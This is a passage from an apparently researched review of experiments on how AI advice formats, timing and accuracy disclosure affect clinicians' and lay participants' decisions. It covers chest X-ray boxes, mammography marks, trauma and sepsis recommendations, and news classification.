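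Boxes probably count as more automation than example images. Both came with a full diagnosis, but the boxes also showed where the abnormality was, while a physician with an example image had to search the radiograph for something similar. The boxes helped most with a rib fracture, which is easy to overlook. With correct advice, 64% of physicians diagnosed it when they had a box, and 46% when they had an example image instead.

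The experimenters also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the AI, which they called "simple trust". Physicians with boxes agreed faster, including when the advice was wrong. If they had mainly used the boxes to check the advice, they should have resisted wrong advice more, or at least agreed with it more slowly. On the one healthy X-ray in the set, when the AI wrongly diagnosed pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with an example image. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one Bernstein found for false positives.

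Another study gives some support for the larger benefit from correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians advice that was always right, with or without an annotation showing where the abnormality was. The annotation raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors who weren't radiologists and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the gain for radiologists was not statistically significant. Radiologists need less help finding an abnormality once they know what it is.

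Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, found no such benefit with a commercial model. Ten radiologists read 140 X-rays, and the researchers measured how well they told patients with lung nodules or masses from healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists scored 0.82 alone, 0.87 with a text result, 0.77 with text and a confidence score, and 0.80 with text, a confidence score and an overlay showing the location. Neither of the last two scores differed significantly from reading alone, though eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with all three. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists had only 25 seconds per image, which may not have been enough to use the extra information. The scores also combine cases with right and wrong advice, so a larger gain from right advice could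 have been offset by a larger loss from wrong advice.

Later experiments have compared more formats but have not settled the question. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed AI diagnoses with boxes, heatmaps, written reports or combinations of these to 33 physicians and medical students. Participants trusted about half of the false diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most errors. But each format had only one correct and one false diagnosis, so a format could lead to more errors simply because its image was hard to diagnose.

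### One reader who followed the boxes

Averages over a few radiologists can hide very different behaviour. In the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, the AI's boxes missed 24 of the 120 nodules, and on half of those images a false box appeared elsewhere. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Nodules found, of the 24 that the boxes missed | With boxes | Without boxes |
|---|---|---|
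| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 14 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Radiologist 3 | 13 | 11 |

Together, the three radiologists found 57% of these nodules without the boxes and 44% with them, a fall of about 12 points. The entire fall came from Radiologist 2, who spent a median of about five seconds on a correctly marked image, against 13 to 15 for the other two, and agreed with the boxes on 95% of all images. All three knew that the AI was supposed to have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, so ignorance of the error rate doesn't explain Radiologist 2's reliance on the boxes.

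The degree of automation describes only what the software does. With the same display, one radiologist can search the image as usual while another barely searches at all. A hospital that looked only at the average fall in performance would miss the reader who most needed attention. Bernstein's analysis had only five readers, so one who barely searched could have changed any of the comparisons.

### When the AI's result stays on file

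The two label-only sessions in Bernstein's experiment gave identical advice, so the degree of automation was the same. Yet the fall was about six points larger on both kinds of error when radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. This comparison is better controlled than the one with the box because the order of these sessions varied between readers. The difference was significant for false positives (p = .03) but not for missed cancers (p = .13). Like the effect of the box, it amounts to very few readings, about two of the 40 false-positive readings.

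Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI on the record because of what might happen in court. Later experiments with mock jurors show the worry is reasonable. Jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* (2025). When the radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when jurors were also told how often the AI's negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

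Fear of being sued should mainly make radiologists accept an "Abnormal" label, because dismissing one that turns out to be right exposes them to a lawsuit. Ordering a scan after a "Normal" label carries little legal risk. But keeping the record increased false positives by 5.5 points and missed cancers by a similar 6.3, so legal caution may not be the whole explanation. Radiologists may also dislike being seen to disagree with the AI. The experiment could not reproduce the real stakes, because everyone knew that no patient's care or lawsuit depended on the answers.

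Jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist read the image only once, with the AI's result already in view, than when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading each image twice would take longer but should reduce a radiologist's legal liability for a missed finding.

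## Laboratory cancer search with automatic, optional and delayed computer marks

Few radiologists have time to read thousands of images for an experiment, so some of the chest X-ray comparisons relied on only two or three readings. Psychologists at the University of Warwick avoid this problem by training people with no medical background to look for cancers in mammograms. The results can't show how many cancers a hospital would miss, but the researchers can vary how an aid presents its output and collect many more answers for each version.

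In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants search mammograms for cancer. The researchers take mammograms of healthy breasts and paste one of four cancers into some of them, at a random place where it can be recognised when looked at directly. Participants study examples and practise, then press one key for "cancer" and another for "no cancer". On some images, a red box marks an area that a detection program supposedly found suspicious. The researchers place the boxes themselves, so all the supposed program's errors are seeded.

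Kunar's participants saw 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of them with cancer. The box was on the cancer in 60 of the 100 cancer cases, somewhere else in 20, and absent from 20. It also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy mammograms. An image with a box therefore had about a 26% chance of containing cancer, and an image without one about 3%. Someone who called every image without a box healthy would be right 97% of the time on those images, but would miss a fifth of the cancers.

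### Why people miss rare targets

The cancers are deliberately rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets make up well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an earlier experiment that Kunar describes, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

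Part of the reason is that people give up sooner when most searches find nothing. Eye-tracking shows that they make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target at all. They also demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates this caution from a loss of ability. It measures ability as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

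The hit rate is the share of cancers a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy images the person calls cancer. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. If the same person becomes more cautious about reporting cancer, the rates might drop to 70% and 7%, and d′ would still be about 2. The person would miss nearly twice as many cancers but would be just as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

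A correct box counters both causes, because it draws the eye to the cancer and makes people more willing to report it. An aid can therefore help a lot when targets are rare, but people also search less themselves, which leaves them less to fall back on when the aid fails.

### Boxes shown at once, on request or after a first search

Kunar ran two experiments, each with 20 participants whose average age was about 19. Participants did both conditions of their experiment, in separate sessions of about two hours. In the automatic condition, the boxes appeared together with the mammogram. In the first experiment, Kunar compared this with a condition in which participants searched the image, gave an answer, and could then ask to see the program's result and change their minds. In the second experiment's comparison condition, participants also answered first, but they were always shown the program's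 result afterward.

| | On request, compared with automatic | Delayed, compared with automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, box in the right place | More misses | More misses (11% against 6%) |
| Cancer, box only in a wrong place | No significant difference | Fewer misses |
| Cancer, no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All cancers | 32% missed against 26% | 21% missed against 29% |
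| False alarms on healthy images | 17% against 30% | No significant difference |

Participants asked for the program's result on only 34% of images, which probably explains most of the difference in the first comparison. They missed more cancers because they saw fewer correct boxes, and raised fewer false alarms because they also saw fewer false ones. When they did ask, they missed about as many cancers as with automatic boxes. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists also had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and they did so on 84% of mammograms. The low uptake here may therefore be peculiar to volunteers with 1,000 images to get through. Some volunteers were clearly hurrying. Kunar excluded one for answering mostly in under a fifth of a second, and discarded 14% of the others' data as too fast or too slow.

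The second experiment is the better test of timing, because everyone saw every box. Delaying the boxes reduced the benefit of correct ones, since participants missed 11% of correctly marked cancers instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "no cancer" were reluctant to change their answer. In the pooled data of Berger and colleagues, people also mostly kept their first answer when correct advice contradicted it.

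In return, participants missed fewer of the cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. If the overall averages weight the three kinds of cancer image equally, participants missed roughly 40% of these cancers when boxes were automatic and 26% when they were delayed. If the averages weight every image equally, they missed roughly 64% and 36%. Kunar did not compare either condition with unaided search, but the same people took part in both, so their unaided accuracy cancels out. Delay reduced the harm from incorrect or missing boxes by more than it reduced the benefit from correct ones.

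Kunar concludes that delayed boxes should be the default in all clinical settings. This is too broad, because their advantage depends on how often the program fails. The boxes in the experiment missed 40% of the cancers, so a smaller fall in detection when the program failed made a large difference. On the rough figures above, delayed boxes find more cancers only if the program fails on more than about 15% to 26% of them. With a better program, automatic boxes would find more, unless people trusted it more and so did worse when it failed.

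It is also unclear whether delay helped people resist wrong boxes. Participants reported whether a cancer was present, but not where it was, so someone who missed the cancer, then saw a box on healthy tissue and switched to "cancer", would count as having found it. Kunar thinks participants often trusted the box in this way. Their second answers took half a second on average, against 1.25 seconds for the first, which leaves little time for another search. Delay also made no significant difference on cancer images without any box, where there was nothing to prompt a switch. But if delayed boxes made people readier to say "cancer", false alarms should have risen on healthy images with a box, and they didn't. Asking participants to click on the cancer would show whether they had found it.

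### A blank screen or an all-clear

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested whether an explicit all-clear misleads people more than no message. They ran four experiments, using a written message beside the mammogram instead of a box on it. Each participant saw 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The program flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images.

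| Experiment | Participants | Message on flagged images | Message on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, and the gap between their misses on unflagged and flagged cancers was wider. Together, these results mean they missed more of the unflagged cancers when the screen gave an all-clear than when it was blank. There was no unaided group, but all four experiments used the same images. If their participants were equally able, the explicit all-clear reduced detection of unflagged cancers more than the blank screen did.

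A program that gives a result for every image automates more of the analysis than one that responds only when it finds something. The routine-failure trade-off therefore predicts the larger fall, but it also predicts a larger gain when the program is right, and that gain did not appear. Correct all-clears on healthy images should have reduced false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was no lower with them. In this experiment, the additional automation did harm without any visible benefit.

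The effect of the wording is less clear. The gap in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers was wider with "present" than with "likely", which suggests that people relied more on the definite message. But part of that difference comes from the second experiment, where participants missed more of the cancers flagged "likely" than of those with no message at all. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, and it did not recur in the fourth experiment, which used the same word. They recommend the first version, which showed a definite message only on suspicious images, because it led to the fewest misses overall.

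### Telling people about the errors

Regulators often want developers to tell users how accurate an AI is. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested the effect of doing so on about 640 online participants. Each saw 200 mammograms, 12 of them with cancer. Three programs drew boxes that correctly marked 33%, 67% and 83% of the cancers, and the researchers told half of each program's users its figure. A group of 44 searched without boxes.

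Knowing the program's accuracy made no difference to the number of missed cancers. It increased false alarms with the two less accurate programs but not with the most accurate one. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the information made people trust the boxes too much. That does not fit well with the lack of an effect at 83%, when people would be most likely to trust the boxes. They also suggest the opposite, that people who heard a low figure stopped using the boxes. Comparison with the unaided group supports this second explanation, because participants who knew the accuracy performed much like people with no program. With the 33% program, participants who had not been told its accuracy raised significantly fewer false alarms than the unaided group.

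The stated figure was also easy to misunderstand. It was the share of cancers that the program marked, not the share of boxes that contained a cancer. Every version of the program also put boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images, so only 10 of the 58 boxes (17%) from the "83%" program were on a cancer. For the "33%" program, the share was 7%. Anyone who took the stated figure as the chance that a box was right would have greatly overestimated that chance. The experiment therefore shows that disclosing one kind of accuracy can backfire, but not that users are better off without any accuracy information.

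Unlike the other Warwick experiments, this one had an unaided group. None of the six groups with boxes differed significantly from it in total misses. But that total combines cancers that the program marked correctly with those it didn't, so the comparison can't show separately how much people gained when the program was right and lost when it was wrong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites two earlier laboratory studies, one in which people searched mammograms for cancers and one in which they searched for a letter among other letters. In both, people missed more targets when the marks were wrong than when there were never any marks.

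Kunar and Watson also tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 new participants. Telling people that the boxes could make them miss a cancer had no measurable effect compared with praising the boxes. A blunter warning, that the boxes were often wrong and participants should ignore them, reduced both false alarms and misses on images with wrong boxes when half of the mammograms contained cancer. When only a tenth contained cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Even participants told to ignore the boxes did worse when the boxes were wrong. The instruction may stop people from believing a wrong box without making them search longer for cancers they rarely find.

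### Graded marks and plain verdicts

A yes-or-no mark appears wherever the program's score for likely cancer passes a fixed cutoff. A graded mark shows how high the score is and lets the user choose the cutoff. This is the closest the laboratory work comes to comparing information with a verdict, although both marks belong to the analysis stage. If the trade-off holds, the yes-or-no mark should help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

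A 2017 laboratory study with untrained participants and artificial images found that graded marks can be more effective than binary ones. The overall advantage could come from a larger gain when the marks are right, a smaller loss when they are wrong, or both. These effects are hard to separate because it isn't obvious when a graded mark is wrong. A faint mark on healthy tissue is arguably correct, since it means that cancer is possible but unlikely. To count it as right or wrong, a researcher has to set the cutoff that the graded display was meant to leave open.

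In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) had eight professional readers in British screening centres examine about 10,000 old mammograms, first alone and then with marks that were larger where the program rated cancer more likely. Among healthy women whose largest mark was for a possible mass, readers recalled 10% when that mark was large and 5% when it was small. Among women with a cancerous mass that the program marked correctly, they recalled 94% when the mark was large and 71% when it was small. Readers may have given more weight to large marks, or the program may have put large marks on the places that already looked worst to them. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group with marks of a single size.

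Graded advice did worse in a more recent experiment. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students searched baggage X-rays for weapons and other forbidden items with a simulated program that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The program gave either a plain "Danger" or "Safe", or one of four messages, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The two formats did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%, but at 90% participants did better with the plain verdict. With the graded messages their d′ was 1.87, well below the 2.56 the program would have scored on its own, so they would have done better to follow its advice every time. Only six people used the program at each level of accuracy, which is too few to overturn the earlier result, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that more detailed advice always leads to better decisions.

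Zhou also included a version that hid every bag the program judged safe, which is the highest degree of automation in any of these search experiments. Under its settings, the program would hide 9 of every 30 forbidden items when it was 70% reliable and 3 of every 30 when it was 90% reliable. Nobody can find an item in a hidden image, so accuracy on those items must fall from its unaided level to zero. Participants with the 90% program nevertheless gave this version their highest average ratings for trust.

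Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, compared different formats, again with baggage. Their 140 participants worked unaided, with an alert that a forbidden item was present, with an alert that also showed its exact location, or with a free choice among these. The aids had either low or high reliability. Participants detected items clearly better and faster when the alert showed the location, while free choice brought no benefit. The two alerts differ in the same way as the label and the label with a box on chest X-rays, and the more automated one gave better overall performance. Like the 2017 result, this doesn't separate the gain from correct advice from the loss from wrong advice.

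### Is timing a degree of automation?

The boxes in Kunar's experiments appeared in the same kinds of places whether participants saw them at once, on request or after a first search. The degree of automation, as defined by stages and levels, was therefore the same in all three conditions.

One can reasonably argue against this, because a box that appears with the image determines where people look first and so takes over part of the search, while a delayed box only adds to a search the person has already made. Matsumoto and colleagues similarly say that radiologists can search systematically as usual if the marks come second, but may search differently from the start if the marks are already there. However, the first search may be incomplete. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of the image when they knew marks would follow.

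The interpretation of the second experiment depends on whether a delayed box counts as less automation. If it does, less automation brought a smaller gain and a smaller fall, as expected from the trade-off. If timing is separate from automation, the experiment shows that the gain and fall can shrink together while the software does the same work. Keeping timing separate is more useful because a designer can delay any type of advice, whether a box, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. An experiment that changed the timing and type of advice together could not show which one mattered. In a later trauma-care experiment, doctors saw all of the advice only after making a first decision, and this delay may have made every version less harmful.

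User control fits the definition even less well. An optional program has the same capabilities as one that is always open, but the user determines how much of the work it does. Kunar's participants opened theirs on a third of images, while the radiologists in the online experiment opened theirs on most, so the same design choice could lead to very different amounts of reliance.

### From students to radiologists

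The basic effect also appears in professionals. Professional readers in the British eye-tracking experiment missed many more cancers when a commercial AI had failed to mark them. Kunar and Watson cite another study in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities outside the marked areas. It is much less certain that the remedies would also work for professionals.

In the laboratory, anyone who looks straight at a cancer can recognise it, so most misses are probably failures to look. Radiologists can also look at a cancer and judge it harmless, and some of the screening results suggest that the lack of an AI mark makes this more likely. Searching before seeing the AI's marks might therefore protect against failures to look but not against misjudgements. The Milan experiment gives this some support, because its breast radiologists followed wrong advice nearly as often when they had already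 given their own rating as when the advice came first.

The students' first search also took little more than a second, while the British readers spent a median of 25 seconds even on cases without marks. The students saw the same four cancers repeatedly, in a single view, with no earlier mammograms for comparison. The false boxes were placed at random on healthy tissue, whereas a real program's false marks tend to fall on tissue that looks suspicious. Those marks would be harder to reject than the random boxes, though radiologists would also be more skilled at rejecting them.

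Kunar describes an earlier study in which radiologists detected masses better when marks were available on request than when they appeared automatically, whereas the students missed more cancers with marks on request. Kunar notes that the radiologists' set contained many more cancers than real screening does and that they saw some of the mammograms more than once. The radiologists may also have asked for the marks more often than the students did, though the earlier study didn't report exactly how often they asked.

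## Trauma decisions with an information display or added recommendations

Older experiments with aircraft aids found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for emergency decisions about badly injured children. Clinicians made better decisions with recommendations, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers detected no loss of accuracy when the recommendation was wrong. The second result seems to contradict the trade-off, but wrong advice had very few chances to do harm in this experiment.

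### The two displays

When an injured child reaches the emergency department, the team leader typically listens to reports from the ambulance crew and the examining doctor, then decides whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Mastrianni and colleagues turned 12 past cases from a children's hospital in Washington into timed exercises. In each exercise, a recorded voice reported the findings over about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to answer yes or no for each treatment.

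Each participant handled three cases without an aid and three with an information display. The display collected the findings as the voice reported them, highlighted abnormal ones and colour-coded changes in vital signs. In the other six cases, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the recording ended. The researchers simulated the system and planted errors in three of each participant's 12 recommendations. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

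The display with recommendations is the more automated of the two, because it does everything the other does and also estimates risks and proposes an action. This makes the experiment one of the few direct comparisons of two degrees of automation with clinicians. It can test whether accuracy improves more with more automation. But the researchers planted errors only in the recommendations, so it can't test whether errors lower accuracy more with more automation, which would also require measuring the effect of a wrong information display.

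### Accuracy with each display

Thirty-five clinicians took part, more than half of them surgeons or surgical trainees. The researchers left out one who had trouble with the videos and analysed 816 decisions by the other 34. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* reports that participants decided correctly 55.8% of the time without an aid, 56.3% with the information display and 64.4% with recommendations.

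The researchers compared the conditions using odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct decision in one condition by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column shows roughly what each interval would mean for someone who starts at 56% accuracy.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Change from 56% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 5 to 21 points higher |
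| Information against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 6 points lower to 16 higher |
| Recommendations against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 1 point lower to 17 higher |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The last row compares recommendations directly with the information display, and the result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one, so these results don't establish that recommendations work and information doesn't. The information display may have helped a good deal or done slight harm. Its odds ratio of 1.26 comes almost entirely from the statistical adjustment for specialty, difficulty and other factors, since the raw percentages differ by only about one decision in 204.

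It is also doubtful that the recommendations caused the whole improvement. The two displays were identical until the recording ended, yet among answers that participants settled on before then, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. Some of this gap arises because wrong answers that participants later corrected are not counted as early answers. Including the changed answers lowers the 64% only to about 62%, so most of the gap existed before anyone saw a recommendation. Participants may have listened more carefully when they expected the system to check their answers, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

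### The decisions that met a wrong recommendation

Each of the 34 participants received three wrong recommendations, so wrong advice could have done harm in 102 decisions. Mastrianni and colleagues recorded when participants chose and changed their answers, which makes it possible to follow each of these decisions.

| What the clinician did | Wrong recommendation | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|
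| Moved to the next case before it appeared | 31 | 103 |
| Already had the right answer and kept it | 29 | 88 |
| Already had the wrong answer and kept it | 26 | 51 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 1 | 15 |
| Gave a first answer afterwards, which was right | 6 | 29 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 2 | 18, together with the next row |
| Gave a first answer afterwards, which was wrong | 6 | |
| Ran out of time | 1 | 2 |
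| Total | 102 | 306 |

(The paper describes 15 of the 18 as changes to a wrong answer and doesn't account for the other three. It would be odd if correct advice had talked so many more people out of a right answer than wrong advice did, so some of the 15 were probably first answers.)

In 31 of the 102 decisions, the clinician never saw the wrong recommendation. In another 58, the clinician had already chosen an answer when it appeared. Two of those 58 answers then changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, so the visible harm from wrong advice was a net loss of one right answer, from 31 to 30.

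Wrong advice may have done some harm that these counts can't show. In 26 decisions, the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer, and the system then agreed with it. Some of these answers might have changed if the system had given no advice, since participants changed their answers in 11% of all decisions in the experiment. An unaided group answering the same questions would show whether the wrong advice stopped people from correcting themselves, but the researchers do not report unaided accuracy on these decisions.

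Only 12 decisions resembled the usual experiment on wrong advice, in which people see the advice before they commit to an answer. Six of the 12 were right. With so few decisions, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

### What the null result can exclude

Mastrianni and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct and incorrect recommendations (p = 0.47). This comparison combines the accuracy gained from correct advice, the accuracy lost from incorrect advice, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of decisions that remains after statistical adjustment.

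If decisions were truly as good after wrong recommendations as after right ones, the content of the recommendations could not explain the study's main result, that recommendations improved decisions. Either the test missed a real difference, or the improvement came from something else, such as being prompted to think again.

The test could easily have missed a difference. It included all 408 decisions in the cases with recommendations, but 134 of them could not have been affected because the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared. A rough calculation that treats the decisions as independent gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 15 percentage points between the 306 decisions with right advice and the 102 with wrong advice. The gap among the decisions that could have been affected would have to be about 23 points to produce that overall gap. The experiment had a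 good chance of detecting effects as large as those in the mammography experiments, but not an effect of ten points, which would still matter when deciding whether to operate on a child's brain.

The placement of the errors also limited the harm they could do. To make the errors realistic, the researchers put them on borderline decisions, where a statistical model gave the patient a middling risk of needing the treatment. Clinicians were already wrong on many of these decisions, so wrong advice could overturn only 31 right answers. The risk estimate shown beside the recommendation may also have warned them that the case was uncertain. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation with 38 physicians, instead used unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate, which makes them easier to reject. Neither experiment shows what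 happens when plausible wrong advice contradicts a clinician who would usually be right.

The trauma clinicians changed two of the 31 right answers at risk to wrong ones, or 6%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 21%. In the pooled data of Berger and colleagues, people gave up a correct answer about 20% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it. The trauma clinicians may have been much more resistant to wrong advice than those people, or about equally resistant.

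In a September 2026 experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it ran in the background and they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19). This is not evidence that the suggestions were harmless, because the data are also compatible with a fivefold increase in the odds of giving the AI's wrong diagnosis.

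The trauma result should therefore change the overall picture little. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, lists among its most robust findings that clinicians perform substantially worse after incorrect recommendations. The trauma experiment is not strong evidence against that, because it exposed only 71 decisions to wrong advice, and in most of them the advice came after the clinician had chosen.

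### Does late advice protect a judgement already made?

The most favourable interpretation is that the timing protected the clinicians. They had listened to the whole case and usually reached an answer before the recommendation appeared, so they could weigh it against their own reasoning. They gave up two of 31 right answers after wrong advice and fixed 15 of about 66 wrong answers (23%) after correct advice. If these rates are typical, late recommendations keep a useful part of the gain in accuracy from correct advice and prevent most of the fall from wrong advice. One emergency physician said that contrary advice was useful even when wrong because "it forces me to stop and think".

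Some later evidence supports the first half of this. *Trauma triage is challenging* (Goldbaum, 2026) describes a study in which a language model interpreted emergency calls about injured children and recommended how large a trauma team to assemble. When staff saw the model's output after making a wrong decision, their odds of correcting it tripled. Goldbaum doesn't report how often the output led them to abandon a right decision. In the Warwick laboratory, when the computer's marks were wrong, people missed fewer cancers if they saw the marks only after a first search.

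But committing to an answer first does not protect everyone from wrong advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, they accepted the AI's in 79% of cases, and they were right in 96% of those. However, they abandoned 13 of the correct first diagnoses that the AI contradicted and kept at most 33, so they lost at least 28% of them.

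The trauma clinicians' aid was wrong a quarter of the time, whereas the ear specialists and trainees had one that was nearly always right when it disagreed with them. The trauma clinicians also had little time to reconsider, and 12 of the 35 said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system had been trained. Their resistance could therefore reflect distrust as much as timing. To separate the two, an experiment would have to show the same recommendations to some clinicians at the start of the case and to others at the end.

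Correct advice is also less useful when it arrives late. The trauma clinicians had already moved on before a third of the correct recommendations appeared. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a language model either before or after working through a case on their own. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but the physicians who consulted the model first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

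In an emergency, the timing of advice also affects how often it is wrong. About half of the trauma clinicians' first answers came before the findings of the physical examination. A recommendation early enough to influence those answers would have to rely on the same incomplete information, so it would probably be less accurate than a later one. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that a later recommendation may be more accurate but have less effect on what the team does. If the team has already begun preparing for surgery, a correct warning may come too late to save time.

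### When the recommendation is there from the start

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 experiment in which the difference between information and recommendations was much clearer. In the experiment, 438 clinicians read summaries of calls to a mental-health hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Some decided alone. The others saw a language model's output with each summary, either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence. For some of those who saw output, the researchers had trained the model to suggest the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

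Clinicians who worked alone showed no racial or religious bias. With the biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American than for white men. With the biased flags, the difference was 12% and not significant. These two estimates overlap too much to show on their own that flags are safer. Stronger evidence comes from how closely people followed the biased model. A recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.87). Recommendations from the unbiased model also had more influence than its flags (odds ratios 2.74 and 1.57).

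The output that automated more of the decision therefore influenced participants more, whether or not the model was biased, as the trade-off predicts. But the researchers did not define a correct response to each call, so the experiment measured influence, not accuracy. It also used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current language models, though this matters little for how people respond to the wording of advice.

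In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 critical-care physicians in late 2025. The physicians chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They saw either a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The advice came from a real model that did poorly on these cases. A physician who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen one of the best treatments 31.8% of the time.

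Physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.1% of cases without advice, 56.3% with the single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. The single recommendation was significantly better than the options to avoid, but none of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. A single recommendation is more automated than a list of options, so if the trade-off holds, it would do more harm when the advice is poor. Sivaraman and colleagues don't separately report the fall in performance on the poor-advice cases, but the overall result shows no sign of this harm.

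Physicians who saw the recommendation chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But with poor advice, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with a different drug plan, and these neighbouring treatments were often among the best. A clinician who has to answer yes or no about brain surgery has no neighbouring option, and so must either follow a wrong recommendation or reject it.

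## AI that recommends an answer compared with AI that only analyses the options

The trauma experiment could not compare wrong information with wrong recommendations. Experiments with simpler tasks can, if researchers build both kinds of aid from one model so that its mistakes affect both. One aid gives the model's answer, and the other shows only the evidence for and against each option. Tim Miller of the University of Queensland proposed the second kind in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), hoping that people would consider more than one possibility. He accepted that recommendations may still be better for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

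### Three ways to help people sort news

In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 online participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They answered each item alone, saw a model's output, and then gave a final answer. In pilot tests, people working alone got about 80% of the items right.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of output. The Recommender named the category that the model rated most likely and highlighted the words for and against it. The Analyzer highlighted the words for and against all three categories and marked two as the most plausible, without choosing between them. The Devil's Advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's first answer and marked one other category to consider, even when the first answer was the category the model rated most likely.

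The researchers also varied the model. Some participants used BERT, a neural language model that was right on 18 of the 20 items (90%). The others used a simpler statistical model that was right on 13 (65%). Participants knew their model's accuracy.

The Recommender automates more of the decision than the Analyzer because it names the category, which is the whole task. The Devil's Advocate is hard to place on the scale because its output depends on the answer the person has already given.

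| | Model right on 90% of items | Model right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Recommender significantly better than both others | Analyzer highest, but significantly better only than the Devil's Advocate |
| Errors where the model was right | Significantly fewer with the Recommender than with either other role | More with the Devil's Advocate |
| Errors where the model was wrong | Fewer with the Devil's Advocate than with the Analyzer | Fewer with the Analyzer and the Devil's Advocate than with the Recommender |

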